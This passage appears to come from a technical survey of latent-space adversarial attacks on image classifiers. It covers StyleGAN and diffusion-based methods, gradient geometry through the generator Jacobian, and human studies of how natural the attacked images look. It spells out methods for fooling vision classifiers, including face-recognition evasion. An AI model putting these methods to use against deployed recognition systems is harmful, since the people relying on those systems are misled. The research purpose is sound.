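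The attack by Poursaeed and colleagues changes the style values, the noise or both. Each step moves every value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for a wrong label, often the one that was least probable at the start. The attack stops when the classifier mislabels the image, usually after 2 to 10 steps if any wrong label will do. It sets no norm limit on the finished image, but the size and number of steps limit how far the values can move. On LSUN, a collection of scenes and objects, ten steps could change a style value by at most 0.04 and a noise value by at most 2. Attacking a real photograph first requires a search for style and noise values that closely reproduce it.

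Poursaeed and colleagues describe their results as on-the-manifold, but their search has more freedom than a search over the latent code z. StyleGAN normally computes all its style values from z, so an attack that changes them directly can reach combinations that no z would produce. Changing the noise gives even more freedom. For faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a single full-resolution layer takes more than a million noise values, so the search space is not low-dimensional, as a latent space usually is. The researchers generally found the classifier easier to fool through the noise than through the style, although they caution that different step sizes make a fair comparison difficult. The noise's extra dimensions may partly explain the difference.

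### Changing the noise in a diffusion model

Diffusion models cover a much wider range of photographs than earlier generators and give attackers several new places to intervene. Many of these attacks use Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model guided by a text prompt. An attacker can change the starting noise, intervene between denoising steps or change the compressed code.

The first approach requires inverting a photograph into noise. DDIM, a widely used sampling method, makes denoising deterministic, so it can be run approximately backwards. Small errors build up, particularly when the text prompt has a strong influence. Two attacks from 2023 therefore adjust an extra text input, the embedding of an empty prompt, until denoising reproduces the photograph well.

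One of them is DiffAttack, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, designed to fool classifiers whose internals the attacker can't see. The attacker uses gradients from a substitute classifier and hopes that the image also fools the real target. DiffAttack inverts the photograph only part of the way to pure noise, changes the resulting latent and runs the remaining denoising steps. It minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

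- the negative of the substitute classifier's loss, which rewards misclassification;
- the variance of the diffusion model's attention to the object named in the caption, which falls as that attention spreads evenly over the picture;
- the squared difference between the self-attention maps of the changed and unchanged latents, which rises when the picture's structure changes.

DiffAttack has no norm budget. The remaining denoising steps keep the result near the learned manifold by removing much of the fine noise that a gradient attack would add. The self-attention term preserves the structure of the original photograph. Partial inversion also helps preserve it, because diffusion models set the layout in the early denoising steps and add details later, so most of the layout is already in place if DiffAttack starts late in the process. Starting too late leaves little room for an attack, but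 starting too early can badly distort the picture.

The attention-spreading term makes the diffusion model itself less able to link the caption to the object, in the hope that other classifiers will fail too. This could also make the model worse at drawing the object convincingly, so the structure term has to compensate.

Adversarial Content Attack, or ACA, is the work of Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*. They treat Stable Diffusion as a low-dimensional manifold of natural images and search along it by changing the starting noise z_T:

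maximise L(f(Ω(z_T + λ)), y) subject to ‖λ‖∞ ≤ κ.

Ω stands for the whole denoising process, and κ limits the change to the latent noise, as η does in other attacks. The loss includes a small penalty for moving away from the original. ACA leaves the caption unchanged because the caption carries the meaning of the picture. The full denoising process, the fixed caption and the limit on the noise keep the result close to the learned manifold.

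A latent space can be low-dimensional compared with pixel space and still have thousands of dimensions. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 numbers. That is 1/48 as many as the image has pixel values, but hundreds of times more than the 26 to 43 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated for ImageNet.

ACA also approximates the gradient, because an exact calculation would have to pass back through every denoising step, which uses too much memory. Chen, Li and colleagues replace the derivative of the whole denoising process with a constant, about 14.58, which they derive from the formula for adding noise to an image. The derivation treats the noise as fixed, although during denoising the model's noise estimate depends on the latent. The value of the constant makes no difference in practice, because the attack rescales each gradient and then uses only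 the signs of the accumulated result. Each step of the attack still runs the denoising process to produce an image, but ACA chooses the step's direction as if each number in the starting noise affected only the matching number in the final latent.

Both attacks combine a reward for misclassification with a penalty for changing the picture. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) argues that these goals conflict and handles them in separate stages. Fazlija and colleagues tested how natural the images from DiffAttack and ACA look to people.

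### Guiding the denoising steps

An attacker can also keep the starting point fixed and steer the image towards a wrong label while the model generates it. *AdvDiffuser* (2023) does this by perturbing the model's predicted images during denoising, while protecting the regions that matter most for recognising the object.

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, build the push into the sampling formula. At each step, the diffusion model removes some noise under the instruction to draw the true class, giving x̄ₜ₋₁. The attack then adds a gradient from the target classifier:

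x̃ₜ₋₁ = x̄ₜ₋₁ + σₜ² s ∇ log p_f(y_target | x̄ₜ₋₁).

Here s sets the strength of the push, σₜ is the noise level at that step, and p_f is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label. If the model is generating a cat and the target label is "guacamole", each step makes the picture slightly more cat-like and then slightly more likely to be classified as guacamole.

The next denoising step helps keep the result near the learned manifold because it can correct changes that don't fit a cat. The pushes also shrink as the noise level falls. But ScoreAdv doesn't restrict the image to what the model would have generated from the same noise without the attack, and its formula doesn't measure how far the image has moved from that.

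The gradient also has a weakness early in the process, when x̄ₜ₋₁ is still mostly noise, because ordinary classifiers learn from clean images. Huang and Tang recognise this in a version for image-recognition systems, where they compute the gradient on a prediction of the finished picture. The classification formula, however, uses the noisy picture directly.

ScoreAdv can work with or without a reference photograph. When it has one, it identifies the regions that most influence the classifier's recognition of the true class and, at each step, blends in those regions from a noisy copy of the photograph. This ties the result to a real image as well as to the model. After generating each complete image, the attack adjusts the starting noise towards the wrong label and repeats the process.

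### Using only the autoencoder

*Latent Magic* (2023) searches the latent space of Stable Diffusion's pretrained autoencoder, the part that compresses images and restores them. *Latent Transfer Attack* develops this approach, again without the denoising steps. Its search minimises

−(average loss of a substitute classifier) + w · mean of max(|x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε, 0),

where x̃ is the decoded image and w is a weight. The average covers random resizing and cropping, so that the attack doesn't depend on one exact image size. The second part is a soft pixel budget, so this latent-space attack also limits the change in pixels. A hard limit would be awkward, because clipping the pixels and encoding them again would disturb the latent structure, while clipping the code has no fixed equivalent in pixels.

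*Latent Transfer Attack* relies mainly on the decoder to keep its images near the learned manifold. The paper argues that the decoder turns small code changes into smooth, mostly low-frequency changes, which vary gradually across the picture. The attack also blurs the accumulated code change every ten steps to remove fine artifacts. The decoder constrains images less than the denoising in DiffAttack or ACA does, because the autoencoder is designed to reconstruct whatever picture it receives, while the denoising network learns which compressed codes resemble real images. An attack that omits denoising can therefore use codes that the full diffusion model would rarely produce.

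*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* loosens the tie further, because its result is the original photograph plus a difference between two decoded images:

x̃ = x + G(z̃) − G(z).

When the code hasn't changed, the result is exactly the original photograph, so the autoencoder's reconstruction error largely cancels out. The paper also claims that using differences expands the search space from k dimensions to as many as 2k, but that bound applies when both codes can vary. In the attack, z is fixed at the original photograph's code, so the possible results form a shifted copy of the generator's output set and have at most k dimensions.

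### Searching over instructions

Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search over written editing instructions instead of latent codes. A language model that can process images proposes edits to the background, the weather, or the materials and colours, and an image editor carries them out. The search uses the target classifier's confidence scores to choose which instructions to refine or combine, and makes at most 100 classifier queries per photograph.

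The language model compares each successful edit with the original and rejects it if the result looks implausible or the main subject has changed. This check takes the place of a norm budget. Like the second classifier in the 2018 GAN attack, it depends on one model detecting another's errors.

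## Why does a change of latent code alter an image's content instead of adding noise?

A latent-space attack can thicken a stroke in an image where a pixel-space attack, using the same classifier's gradient, adds speckle. When Stutz and colleagues attacked classifiers through a generator, the attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8 and the collar of a pullover. Their pixel-space attacks on the same kinds of images added what looked like random noise. The results differ because a latent-space attack can make only the pixel changes that the generator can produce.

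### From a change of code to a change of pixels

The generator's Jacobian J, which gradient attacks use to turn a pixel gradient into a code gradient, also predicts how the image responds to a change of code. For a code of k numbers, J has k columns. Each column is itself a small picture, showing what happens to the image when one entry rises slightly. If the code changes by a small amount c, the image changes by approximately

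Δx ≈ J c.

Whatever c the attacker picks, Δx is a mixture of the columns of J, which are tangent directions of the learned manifold. If none of the k columns is a mixture of the others, the generator's outputs form a smooth k-dimensional surface, as *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) notes. No small change of code can produce a perturbation perpendicular to all the columns. This is true even of the random search by Zhao and colleagues, which uses no gradient.

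A gradient attack also has to choose among the tangent directions. Let g be the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels. A latent gradient step of size α changes the code by αJᵀg, so the image moves by

Δx ≈ α J Jᵀ g.

A gradient step in pixel space would move the image by αg, so the two steps differ only by the factor JJᵀ. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula, which doesn't depend on a particular generator design. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies the same kind of latent gradient step to any generative model with a low-dimensional latent space that can encode images accurately.

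The singular value decomposition makes the effect of JJᵀ easier to see. It replaces the columns of J with perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_k of length one, which span the same tangent space. Each has a singular value sᵢ, which is how far the image moves along uᵢ when the code moves one unit in the matching direction. Then

J Jᵀ g = s₁²(u₁·g)u₁ + … + s_k²(u_k·g)u_k.

The sum has no term for any normal direction, so the part of the gradient perpendicular to the learned manifold drops out. Each tangent direction is weighted by the square of its singular value. One factor comes from Jᵀ, because the loss is more sensitive to code changes that move the pixels a lot, and the other comes from J, which turns the change of code into a change of pixels.

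### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has only four pixels, listed in the order top left, bottom left, top right, bottom right. A generator starts from plain grey and adjusts it using a latent code of two numbers. The first number controls brightness by adding a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1)/2. The second controls left-right contrast by adding a multiple of (1, 1, −1, −1)/2. In every image the generator makes, the two left pixels match, and so do the two right pixels.

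Let the classifier's pixel gradient be g = (3, −3, 1, 1). The classifier is most sensitive to a difference between the two left pixels, which is something the generator never produces. The latent gradient Jᵀg has two entries:

- brightness: (3 − 3 + 1 + 1)/2 = 1
- contrast: (3 − 3 − 1 − 1)/2 = −1

The latent step therefore raises brightness and lowers contrast by equal amounts, which moves the image along

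(1, 1, 1, 1)/2 − (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 = (0, 0, 1, 1).

This brightens the right half of the picture. The generator discards the rest of the gradient, (3, −3, 0, 0), which would add speckle to the four-pixel picture by making one left pixel lighter and its neighbour darker.

An attacker restricted to the generator's images has to make a larger change to the image. To first order, a change Δx raises the loss by g·Δx, where g is the loss gradient. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the loss by 0.2, starting from an image whose pixels are all 0.5.

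| | Pixel-space step | Latent-space step |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the pixels | (0.03, −0.03, 0.01, 0.01) | (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Resulting image | (0.53, 0.47, 0.51, 0.51) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6) |
| Increase in loss | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Length of the change | 0.045 | 0.141 |

The latent-space step is √10, or about 3.2, times longer. The pixel-space result is therefore much closer to the original by norm, but only the latent-space result is an image the generator could have produced. If real images in this example always have matching pixels on each side, the larger change gives the more realistic image. Dombrowski and colleagues make the same point about digits, where a slight rotation can change many pixels a great deal but should count as a tiny change along the manifold. Stutz and colleagues likewise describe their on-manifold examples as perceptually close to the originals, despite the larger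 pixel changes.

The advantage in realism matters only if people can see the pixel-space perturbation. A speckle of 0.03 may be invisible in a real photograph, in which case the perturbed image looks as real as the original.

### Some latent directions count for more than others

Now shrink the contrast column to a tenth of its size. The generator can still make the same images, since the attacker only has to change the second code number ten times as far. The gradient step, however, becomes

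(1, 1, 1, 1)/2 − 0.01 × (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 = (0.495, 0.495, 0.505, 0.505).

This is almost uniform brightening. For a given amount of pixel change, contrast is still as useful to the attacker as brightness, but its weight has fallen to a hundredth. Raising the loss by 0.2 now takes a pixel change about 40% larger. So the latent gradient doesn't generally give the most efficient direction on the learned manifold. The projected attack by Shamir and colleagues weights all tangent directions equally and would still brighten only the right half.

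Many attacks use only the sign of each entry in the latent gradient. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) updates StyleGAN's variables this way. In the four-pixel example, every code number moves by the same amount, so the small column's size affects the step once instead of twice, and the image moves along (0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55). This step still mostly brightens the image and adds no speckle.

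What an attack changes in an image depends on how the generator scales its code, as well as on the classifier's weaknesses. If a small change in the code changes the lighting a lot but barely turns the head, gradient steps will mainly alter the lighting. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* observes that distances and directions in latent space do not reflect the true relationships on the manifold, and argues for measuring them with a geometry that does.

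### Why the tangent directions carry meaning

The columns of J look like thicker strokes or turned heads because of the generator's training and architecture. The algebra also allows a generator whose columns are speckle patterns, and the same formula would then confine the attacker to speckle.

In a GAN, the discriminator penalises implausible images. If two neighbouring codes both give plausible images, moving from one code to the other changes one plausible image into another. Speckle on the black background of a scanned digit would be easy for the discriminator to detect, so training discourages it. Training discourages only the faults that the discriminator can detect, and the generator can still vary any fine texture or grain that real photographs contain.

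The generator's architecture also makes pixels change together. Image generators usually start from a coarse grid and enlarge it in stages, a process called upsampling. StyleGAN starts at 4 by 4 and doubles the grid's width and height until it reaches 1,024 by 1,024 for the largest face images. One cell of the first grid corresponds to a patch of 256 by 256 pixels in the finished picture, so an early change affects a whole region. A style value is even more constrained because it scales or shifts an entire feature map, a grid recording where one visual feature occurs, so it can't change just one pixel.

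StyleGAN's coarse and fine layers also control different kinds of content. Poursaeed and colleagues report that, in a model trained on bedrooms, style values in the first layers control the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers select the furniture, and the last layers set the colours and the details of materials. When they attacked different groups of the 18 layers, changing the first six produced high-level changes, while changing layers 12 to 18 mainly altered colour. In the derivation, restricting an attack to certain layers restricts it to the corresponding columns of J.

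StyleGAN's noise inputs are an exception. They supply a separate random number for every position in a layer's grid, so in the last layers a column of J can be nearly as local as a single pixel. A latent-space attack can therefore produce something close to noise if the generator has an input that controls it.

A gradient attack chooses directions without regard to what they mean, but researchers can also look for a direction tied to a particular property. Dombrowski and colleagues describe how Goetschalckx and colleagues passed gradients through a classifier and a generator to learn latent directions for cognitive properties, including how memorable a picture is. A single direction can evidently correspond to a property that no simple pattern of pixels defines.

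A single latent direction may change several attributes at once, which researchers then call entangled. If older people in a collection of faces wear glasses more often, a direction that adds both wrinkles and glasses would give plausible portraits. Because the discriminator scores whole images, training would do little to split that direction in two. An attack moving along it would change both attributes, even if the classifier reacted to only one.

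The content an attack changes depends on which latent variables it alters, as Stutz and colleagues' experiments with synthetic letters show. When the attack used the program that had drawn the letters, it visibly shifted, rotated or otherwise transformed them, because the program's latent variables control those transformations. When it used VAE-GANs trained on the same letters, the changes were less pronounced and often affected boldness or small details.

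### Generators that can draw any image

Dombrowski and colleagues developed their mathematics for counterfactual explanations, which are altered images that show what would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. The search is the same as in a latent-space attack, but the aims differ, so turning a handwritten 4 into a genuine 9 succeeds as a counterfactual but fails as an adversarial example.

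Dombrowski and colleagues' main generator is a normalising flow, an invertible network whose code has as many numbers as the image has pixel values. Inversion is exact, so the code loses no information about the original image. Such a smooth, reversible map is called a diffeomorphism, so they call the resulting images diffeomorphic counterfactuals.

The argument so far doesn't cover flows, which have as many code numbers as pixel values. J then has no missing directions, and every speckled image has a code that produces it. The shrunken contrast column suggests why a flow's gradient steps still avoid speckle. If real images fill a very thin sheet instead of a surface with no thickness, the flow must heavily compress a bell curve of ordinary width to fit the sheet's thickness. If moving one unit in code moves the image only 0.01 across the sheet, the singular value is 0.01 and the gradient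 step weights that direction by 0.0001.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a version of this for flows. If a flow's distribution matches the data's closely enough, the squared singular values in the normal directions go to zero as the sheet's thickness does. A second theorem covers autoencoders and GANs. Their codes have fewer numbers than the images have pixels, which already rules out most normal directions, but a few can remain if the code has more numbers than the true manifold has dimensions. The theorem shows that these are suppressed too, provided the generator can produce every real image and its outputs extend beyond the data in those directions.

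Trained generators rarely meet the condition that they can produce every real image. Both theorems also describe a limit, so they don't quantify the movement off the manifold that remains with a particular trained model.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the effect in a toy experiment with a known manifold. They placed data on a helix, a one-dimensional curve in three-dimensional space, and trained a classifier to separate its upper half from its lower half. They then compared 1,000 successful gradient searches in the ordinary space with searches in the latent code of a trained flow. The median distance from the helix was 2.34 for the ordinary searches and 0.01 for the latent ones.

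For images, they could examine the flow's Jacobian but not the true manifold. Averaged over 100 images from each dataset, JJᵀ had a few large eigenvalues (the squared singular values) and many small ones, as expected for a thin sheet. The same compression explains why, on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, pixel-space adversarial examples were very close to their originals in pixels but farther from them in code than the counterfactuals were. If one unit of code moves the image 0.01 across the sheet's thickness, a speckle of length 0.01 in that direction needs a full unit of code.

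The resulting images fit the theory. When the flow turned a 4 into a 9, it closed the gap at the top and kept the stroke width and slant. To make a classifier predict "blond", it changed mostly the hair. It brightened the centre of chest X-rays, which made the heart look enlarged. For a network that counts pedestrians in a shopping mall, it added new people at the edges of the frame or around dark areas. Pixel-space steps against the same networks added mostly unstructured noise.

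Dombrowski and colleagues then tested the altered digits, faces and X-rays on simpler classifiers that they had trained separately. These classifiers gave the target label to the flow's images much more often than to the pixel-space ones. The ten dataset images nearest to each of the flow's images also belonged to the target class more often. Both results support the claim that the latent steps changed class content, although the simpler classifiers were only 85% accurate on ordinary faces and 70% on ordinary X-rays. Neither test had people judge whether the pictures looked natural.

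GANs gave rougher results. A small GAN trained on digits left random pixel artifacts, and a larger one changed the background of portraits when it was only supposed to change the hair. Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that imperfect inversion and the GAN's limited quality were the reasons. Entangled attributes could have the same effect, and the experiment can't show which of these was responsible.

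### Longer steps

The formula Δx ≈ αJJᵀg holds only for small steps, because the learned manifold is curved and J changes from one code to the next. *ACAT* (2023) examines an earlier method, by Cohen and colleagues (2021), that takes one gradient step in latent space and adjusts its size for each image. The resulting images do not always stay on the data manifold and may differ considerably from the original, because a single large step relies on directions calculated at the starting point.

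Taking many small steps and recalculating J each time avoids this error, but the path can still reach codes that were rare in the generator's training. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) warns that plain gradient steps risk leaving the data manifold this way, even though the image stays on the generator's learned manifold. The paper changes how the search measures distance, so that paths count as longer wherever the VAE is uncertain about its output. The search can still cross such regions, but only when necessary.

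### Meaningful gradients without a generator

Pixel-space attacks can also make meaningful changes without a generator if they target a robust classifier, which is one trained to resist small perturbations, for instance by including adversarial examples in its training data. The pixel gradient of a robust classifier picks out recognisable parts of the object, while that of an ordinary classifier looks like static. Researchers call the robust classifier's gradients perceptually aligned. Following them repeatedly can even produce a rough image of a chosen class, although the classifier was never trained to generate images.

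Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain them with the same geometry. Split the gradient g of a classifier's output into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, g_off. If small random noise u is added to the image, the output changes by about g·u. The average squared change is proportional to ‖g‖² for the whole noise and to ‖g_off‖² for its off-manifold part. The share of the classifier's sensitivity that comes from off-manifold noise is therefore

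‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

This is also the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. So if a classifier is relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise, its gradient must lie nearly along the manifold.

In the four-pixel example, the off-manifold share is 18/20, or 90%. Suppose robust training cuts the sensitivity to speckle to a tenth of its original value, so that g becomes (0.3, −0.3, 1, 1). The share falls to about 8%. An ordinary pixel-space step that raises the loss by 0.2 now changes the pixels by about (0.03, −0.03, 0.09, 0.09), which mainly brightens the right half. This step is three times as long as before, which also makes it easier to see. The latent-space step is now only 4% longer than the pixel-space one.

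Robust training can affect the two kinds of direction differently even though it penalises sensitivity in every direction alike. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so reducing it there conflicts with classifying the training images correctly. Training can reduce off-manifold sensitivity without this conflict. For a linear model whose data fill a flat subspace, a penalty on large weights removes the off-manifold sensitivity completely.

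They tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise along or perpendicular to a manifold estimated with an autoencoder. With little or no robust training, off-manifold noise changed the classifier's output more than on-manifold noise. This agrees with Shamir and colleagues' finding that attacks on CIFAR-10 moved images perpendicular to the manifold more than chance would predict. As robust training became stronger, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell while sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed roughly constant. With even stronger training, both sensitivities fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

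Srinivas and colleagues also compared the classifiers' gradients with those of a diffusion model, which point towards more probable images. They measured similarity with a neural-network metric that earlier work had found to match human perception well. The gradients were most alike for classifiers of intermediate robustness, which were still accurate but had become insensitive to off-manifold noise. The researchers acknowledge that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for an ideal classifier, and that they cannot rigorously explain why robust training produces this effect.

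These results support the geometric explanation, but they also suggest that a perturbation can be meaningful without a generator. It needs to run along the manifold, either because a generator removed the off-manifold part of the gradient or because the classifier's gradient had no such part. A pixel-space attack on a robust classifier may therefore look meaningful too, so a study that credits a generator with more natural adversarial images should compare latent-space and pixel-space attacks on the same classifier.

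But the two sources favour different changes. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish the signal in an image, the part that determines its label, from distractors such as an irrelevant background. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier points only along the signal. In one experiment, they added a letter "A" as a distractor to images of digits. An ordinary classifier was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger for a robust classifier.

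A generator produces plausible changes to the background as readily as plausible changes to the object. This helps an attacker, who wants the classifier to err while the true label stays the same. The gradient of an ideal classifier would not help the attacker, because on the manifold such a classifier's output changes only when the most probable label also changes.

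## Do people find GAN-based adversarial images more natural?

Researchers often state as fact that images from a generator's latent space look more natural. Lau and colleagues, who alter photographs to stop face-recognition systems identifying people, write that on-manifold attacks produce "more natural-looking and less conspicuous" examples than off-manifold ones. They attribute this to the images coming from a model of natural images, but they cite no study that asked people to judge the images.

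In the paper's own user study, 45 social media users viewed portraits of ten people, altered with three methods, and chose which versions they would share if they were the person pictured. On average, 68.9% of participants chose the version made with the paper's method, 33.6% chose the one from AMT-GAN, which uses a GAN to change a person's makeup, and 6.2% chose the one from TIP-IM, which adds noise to the pixels.

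Participants clearly preferred the GAN-based portraits to the noisy ones, but this doesn't test whether attacks confined to a generator's images look more natural. The winning method combines a latent-space attack with a pixel-space attack on the hair, so its images weren't purely on-manifold. Which portrait people would post also depends on how flattering it is. Although participants could pick up to three versions of each portrait, they picked about 1.1 on average, so many probably just chose their favourite, even if other versions also looked natural.

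Lau and colleagues also measured naturalness without human judges, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images, and a lower score means the sets are more alike. The latent-space attack on its own scored 27.64. A pixel-space attack on textured regions scored 1.33, and one confined to textured hair scored 0.19. TIP-IM, also a pixel-space attack, scored 38.74.

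Pixel-space attacks therefore had both the best and the worst scores. The best came from the attack on hair, which barely raised the success rate above that of unaltered photographs (18.1% against 12.7%), while the latent-space attack reached 53.0%. FID probably also gives better scores to small pixel changes here, because the near-zero scores suggest that the altered faces were compared with their own originals. A generator that redraws the whole face will score worse on that comparison even if the new face is convincing.

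### Comparisons with pixel noise

Two studies of handwritten digits asked people to judge latent-space and pixel-space attacks directly. For the pixel-space attack, Zhao and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters the image in a single step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Each pixel becomes lighter or darker by the same amount ε, whichever raises the classifier's loss L. This speckles both the strokes and the background of a scanned digit.

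Zhao and colleagues ran what they call a pilot study, using two scans of each digit, 20 in all, and collecting 13 responses to each question. When people compared the two attacks on the digit-reading network LeNet, they said 78% of the time that the latent-space attack had changed the original more naturally. If each pair of images counted as a separate question, the researchers collected 260 judgements, possibly from only 13 people.

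The result also depends on ε. Zhao and colleagues describe their FGSM digits as eroded by noise, but concede that these may not be representative, because a different ε gives substantially different images. The 78% therefore measures preference over FGSM at a single ε, and people might have answered differently if the noise had been fainter.

Song and colleagues dealt with this problem by raising the budget of their pixel-space attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), until it succeeded about as often as the GAN attack. Both attacks targeted the two digit classifiers with mathematical guarantees against small pixel changes. Annotators then saw each adversarial image beside a randomly chosen genuine scan and had to say which was synthetic.

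| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| PGD budget ε | 0.31 | 0.2 |
| Success rate, PGD | 86.0% | 83.5% |
| Success rate, GAN attack | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| PGD image correctly picked out | 92.9% | 87.6% |
| GAN image correctly picked out | 76.8% | 78.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so annotators could usually spot both kinds of image, but the GAN digits fooled them more often. The two attacks' success rates are close for classifier A and less so for classifier B, but they measure different things. All the GAN images fooled the classifier, and success meant that people gave them the intended label. For PGD, success presumably meant only that the classifier erred.

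The choice of classifiers put PGD at a disadvantage. Their guarantees limited any pixel-space attack with a budget of 0.1 to success on at most 35% of training images for A and 5.8% for B. PGD needed a much larger budget, and Song and colleagues say the resulting digits look obviously altered. An ordinary classifier usually errs after a much smaller change.

People spotted PGD digits less often at the smaller of the two budgets, though two classifiers are too few to establish a trend. At a budget of zero, the "attacked" image is a genuine scan, so annotators can only guess. A generated digit, however, contains the generator's flaws even before the attack begins. At some small budget, then, pixel-space images must look at least as real as those from an imperfect generator. This helps the attacker only if a perturbation that small can fool the classifier.

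### Pixel noise on photographs

Pixel noise is also unusually easy to see in images of handwritten digits, because even a few grey specks stand out against a completely black background. A photograph of a gravel path or a woollen jumper has fine texture that can hide a perturbation.

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) asked people whether photographs altered by pixel-space attacks looked natural. They ran PGD on the main object, such as a backpack or mailbox, in 150 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16/255 (about 6% of the range from black to white), and kept the 132 images on which the attack succeeded. Participants saw one image at a time and chose between "natural and realistic" and "not natural or realistic".

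In the AdvCam paper's survey, 130 participants made 1,953 choices across three kinds of attack. They called the PGD images natural 77.3% of the time, the AdvCam images 80.7%, and the images from the third attack, which covers part of the object with a conspicuous patch, 19.0%. AdvCam repaints part of a picture in a chosen style, so that the change might pass for a stain or ordinary wood grain. It has no perturbation budget and doesn't use a generator.

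The gap between PGD and AdvCam is small enough to be chance. Duan and colleagues report an uncertainty of about 1.5 percentage points for each figure and conclude only that AdvCam is as stealthy as PGD. Their survey didn't include a latent-space attack, so it can't rank PGD against a GAN, and the published results don't include unaltered photographs. The survey does show that people can find pixel-space images natural most of the time, even when the images fool a classifier.

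The same paper shows that this can change with the budget. When Duan and colleagues printed adversarial patterns and photographed the prints, faint perturbations no longer worked. To make a classifier label a wood texture as a street sign, PGD needed a budget of 128/255, about half the full range, and its pattern was much easier to notice than AdvCam's. Duan and colleagues didn't ask participants to rate these printed images.

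Two perturbations with the same norm can differ greatly in how visible they are, depending on where they fall in the image. Lau and colleagues say that pixel-space attacks are usually imperceptible but are easier to see on faces, which have large smooth areas. They observed that perturbations in the hair are barely noticeable, while those on the skin are visible to someone who zooms in.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) argues that pixel p-norms match human perception poorly, which makes them a poor measure of what a human inspector would detect. Giving latent-space and pixel-space attacks the same pixel norm is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. Matching their success rates, as Song and colleagues did, is more useful for learning which successful attack would look more natural.

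### How much realism does the attack cost?

A GAN-based image can look wrong because of the generator or because of the attack. Poursaeed and colleagues separated these effects by also showing people unattacked StyleGAN images. The images showed ten kinds of scene, along with cars and cats. The study used 2,400 images of each type, and workers recruited online judged whether each image was real or generated.

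| Image | Taken for real |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN image, no attack | 74.7% |
| After an attack on the noise inputs | 74.3% |
| After an attack on the style values | 70.8% |

Changing the noise inputs lowered the share of images that people took for real by 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance with samples of this size. Changing the style values lowered it by 3.9 points, which is probably not chance. Both drops are small compared with the quarter of unattacked images that people took for generated.

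Style edits change an image's content, while noise edits alter fine detail and are often barely visible. The noise edits, which are closer to ordinary pixel noise, therefore reduce realism less, although both kinds came from the same generator. This complicates the usual claim that attacks confined to a generator's images look more natural. Poursaeed and colleagues note that the coarser style edits made a few images unrecognisable.

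How natural the images look also depends on how far the attacker has to move the latent code. Zhao and colleagues attacked LeNet and a much less accurate random forest (98.7% and 90.5% on ordinary digits). Fooling the forest took an average latent change of 1.24, compared with 1.61 for LeNet. People said the forest's adversarial digits looked handwritten 88% of the time, compared with 71% for LeNet's.

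This is what one would expect if a harder target leads the search to more unusual latent codes, though two classifiers can't establish a general rule. The 78% preference over FGSM comes from the LeNet digits only, because FGSM doesn't work on random forests. People thought nearly three in ten of those digits didn't look handwritten, so the digits may have seemed natural mainly in comparison with FGSM's speckled images.

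In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a GAN to turn pictures of clean traffic signs into pictures of damaged ones. It learned from 4,529 photographs, about half showing signs with damage such as cracks, rust or peeling paint. Their attack, AdvWT, adjusts a latent code that describes the damage until a classifier misreads the sign. The attack tries random changes to the code and widens the search if none succeeds, so signs that are harder to misread may end up with heavier damage.

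Thirty-two people aged 23 to 35 rated signs from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Seventeen had a background in computer vision. Each participant saw ten groups of images, in random order and without labels showing how they had been made. Each group contained a real sign, an AdvWT sign and signs altered by two other attacks, one simulating laser beams and the other shadows.

| Image | Mean rating |
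|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 |
| AdvWT | 3.66 |
| Laser beam | 2.17 |
| Shadow | 1.66 |

AdvWT signs scored much closer to real signs than the others did, but still half a point lower than real signs. Irshad and colleagues tested whether all four kinds of image received the same ratings and found that they clearly did not. This test doesn't show which pairs differ, so it can't support their description of AdvWT as closely matching real signs.

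The study provides little evidence on whether GAN-based images look more natural than pixel noise, because it included no pixel-noise attack. The lasers and shadows may have received low ratings because they were crudely simulated, which Irshad and colleagues mention for the shadows, or because the scenes were odd. Fewer people have seen a sign with a laser beam across it than a rusty one, so they might call even a genuine photograph of the laser beam unrealistic.

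### How a change can be more noticeable and more natural

A person may immediately notice that an image has changed and still think the new version is a real photograph. Fruend and Stalker (2018), in *Measuring human sensitivity to perturbations within the manifold of natural images*, studied this kind of change in experiments on human vision, without trying to fool a classifier. Observers had to recognise pictures with noise added either directly to the pixels or to the latent code of a GAN.

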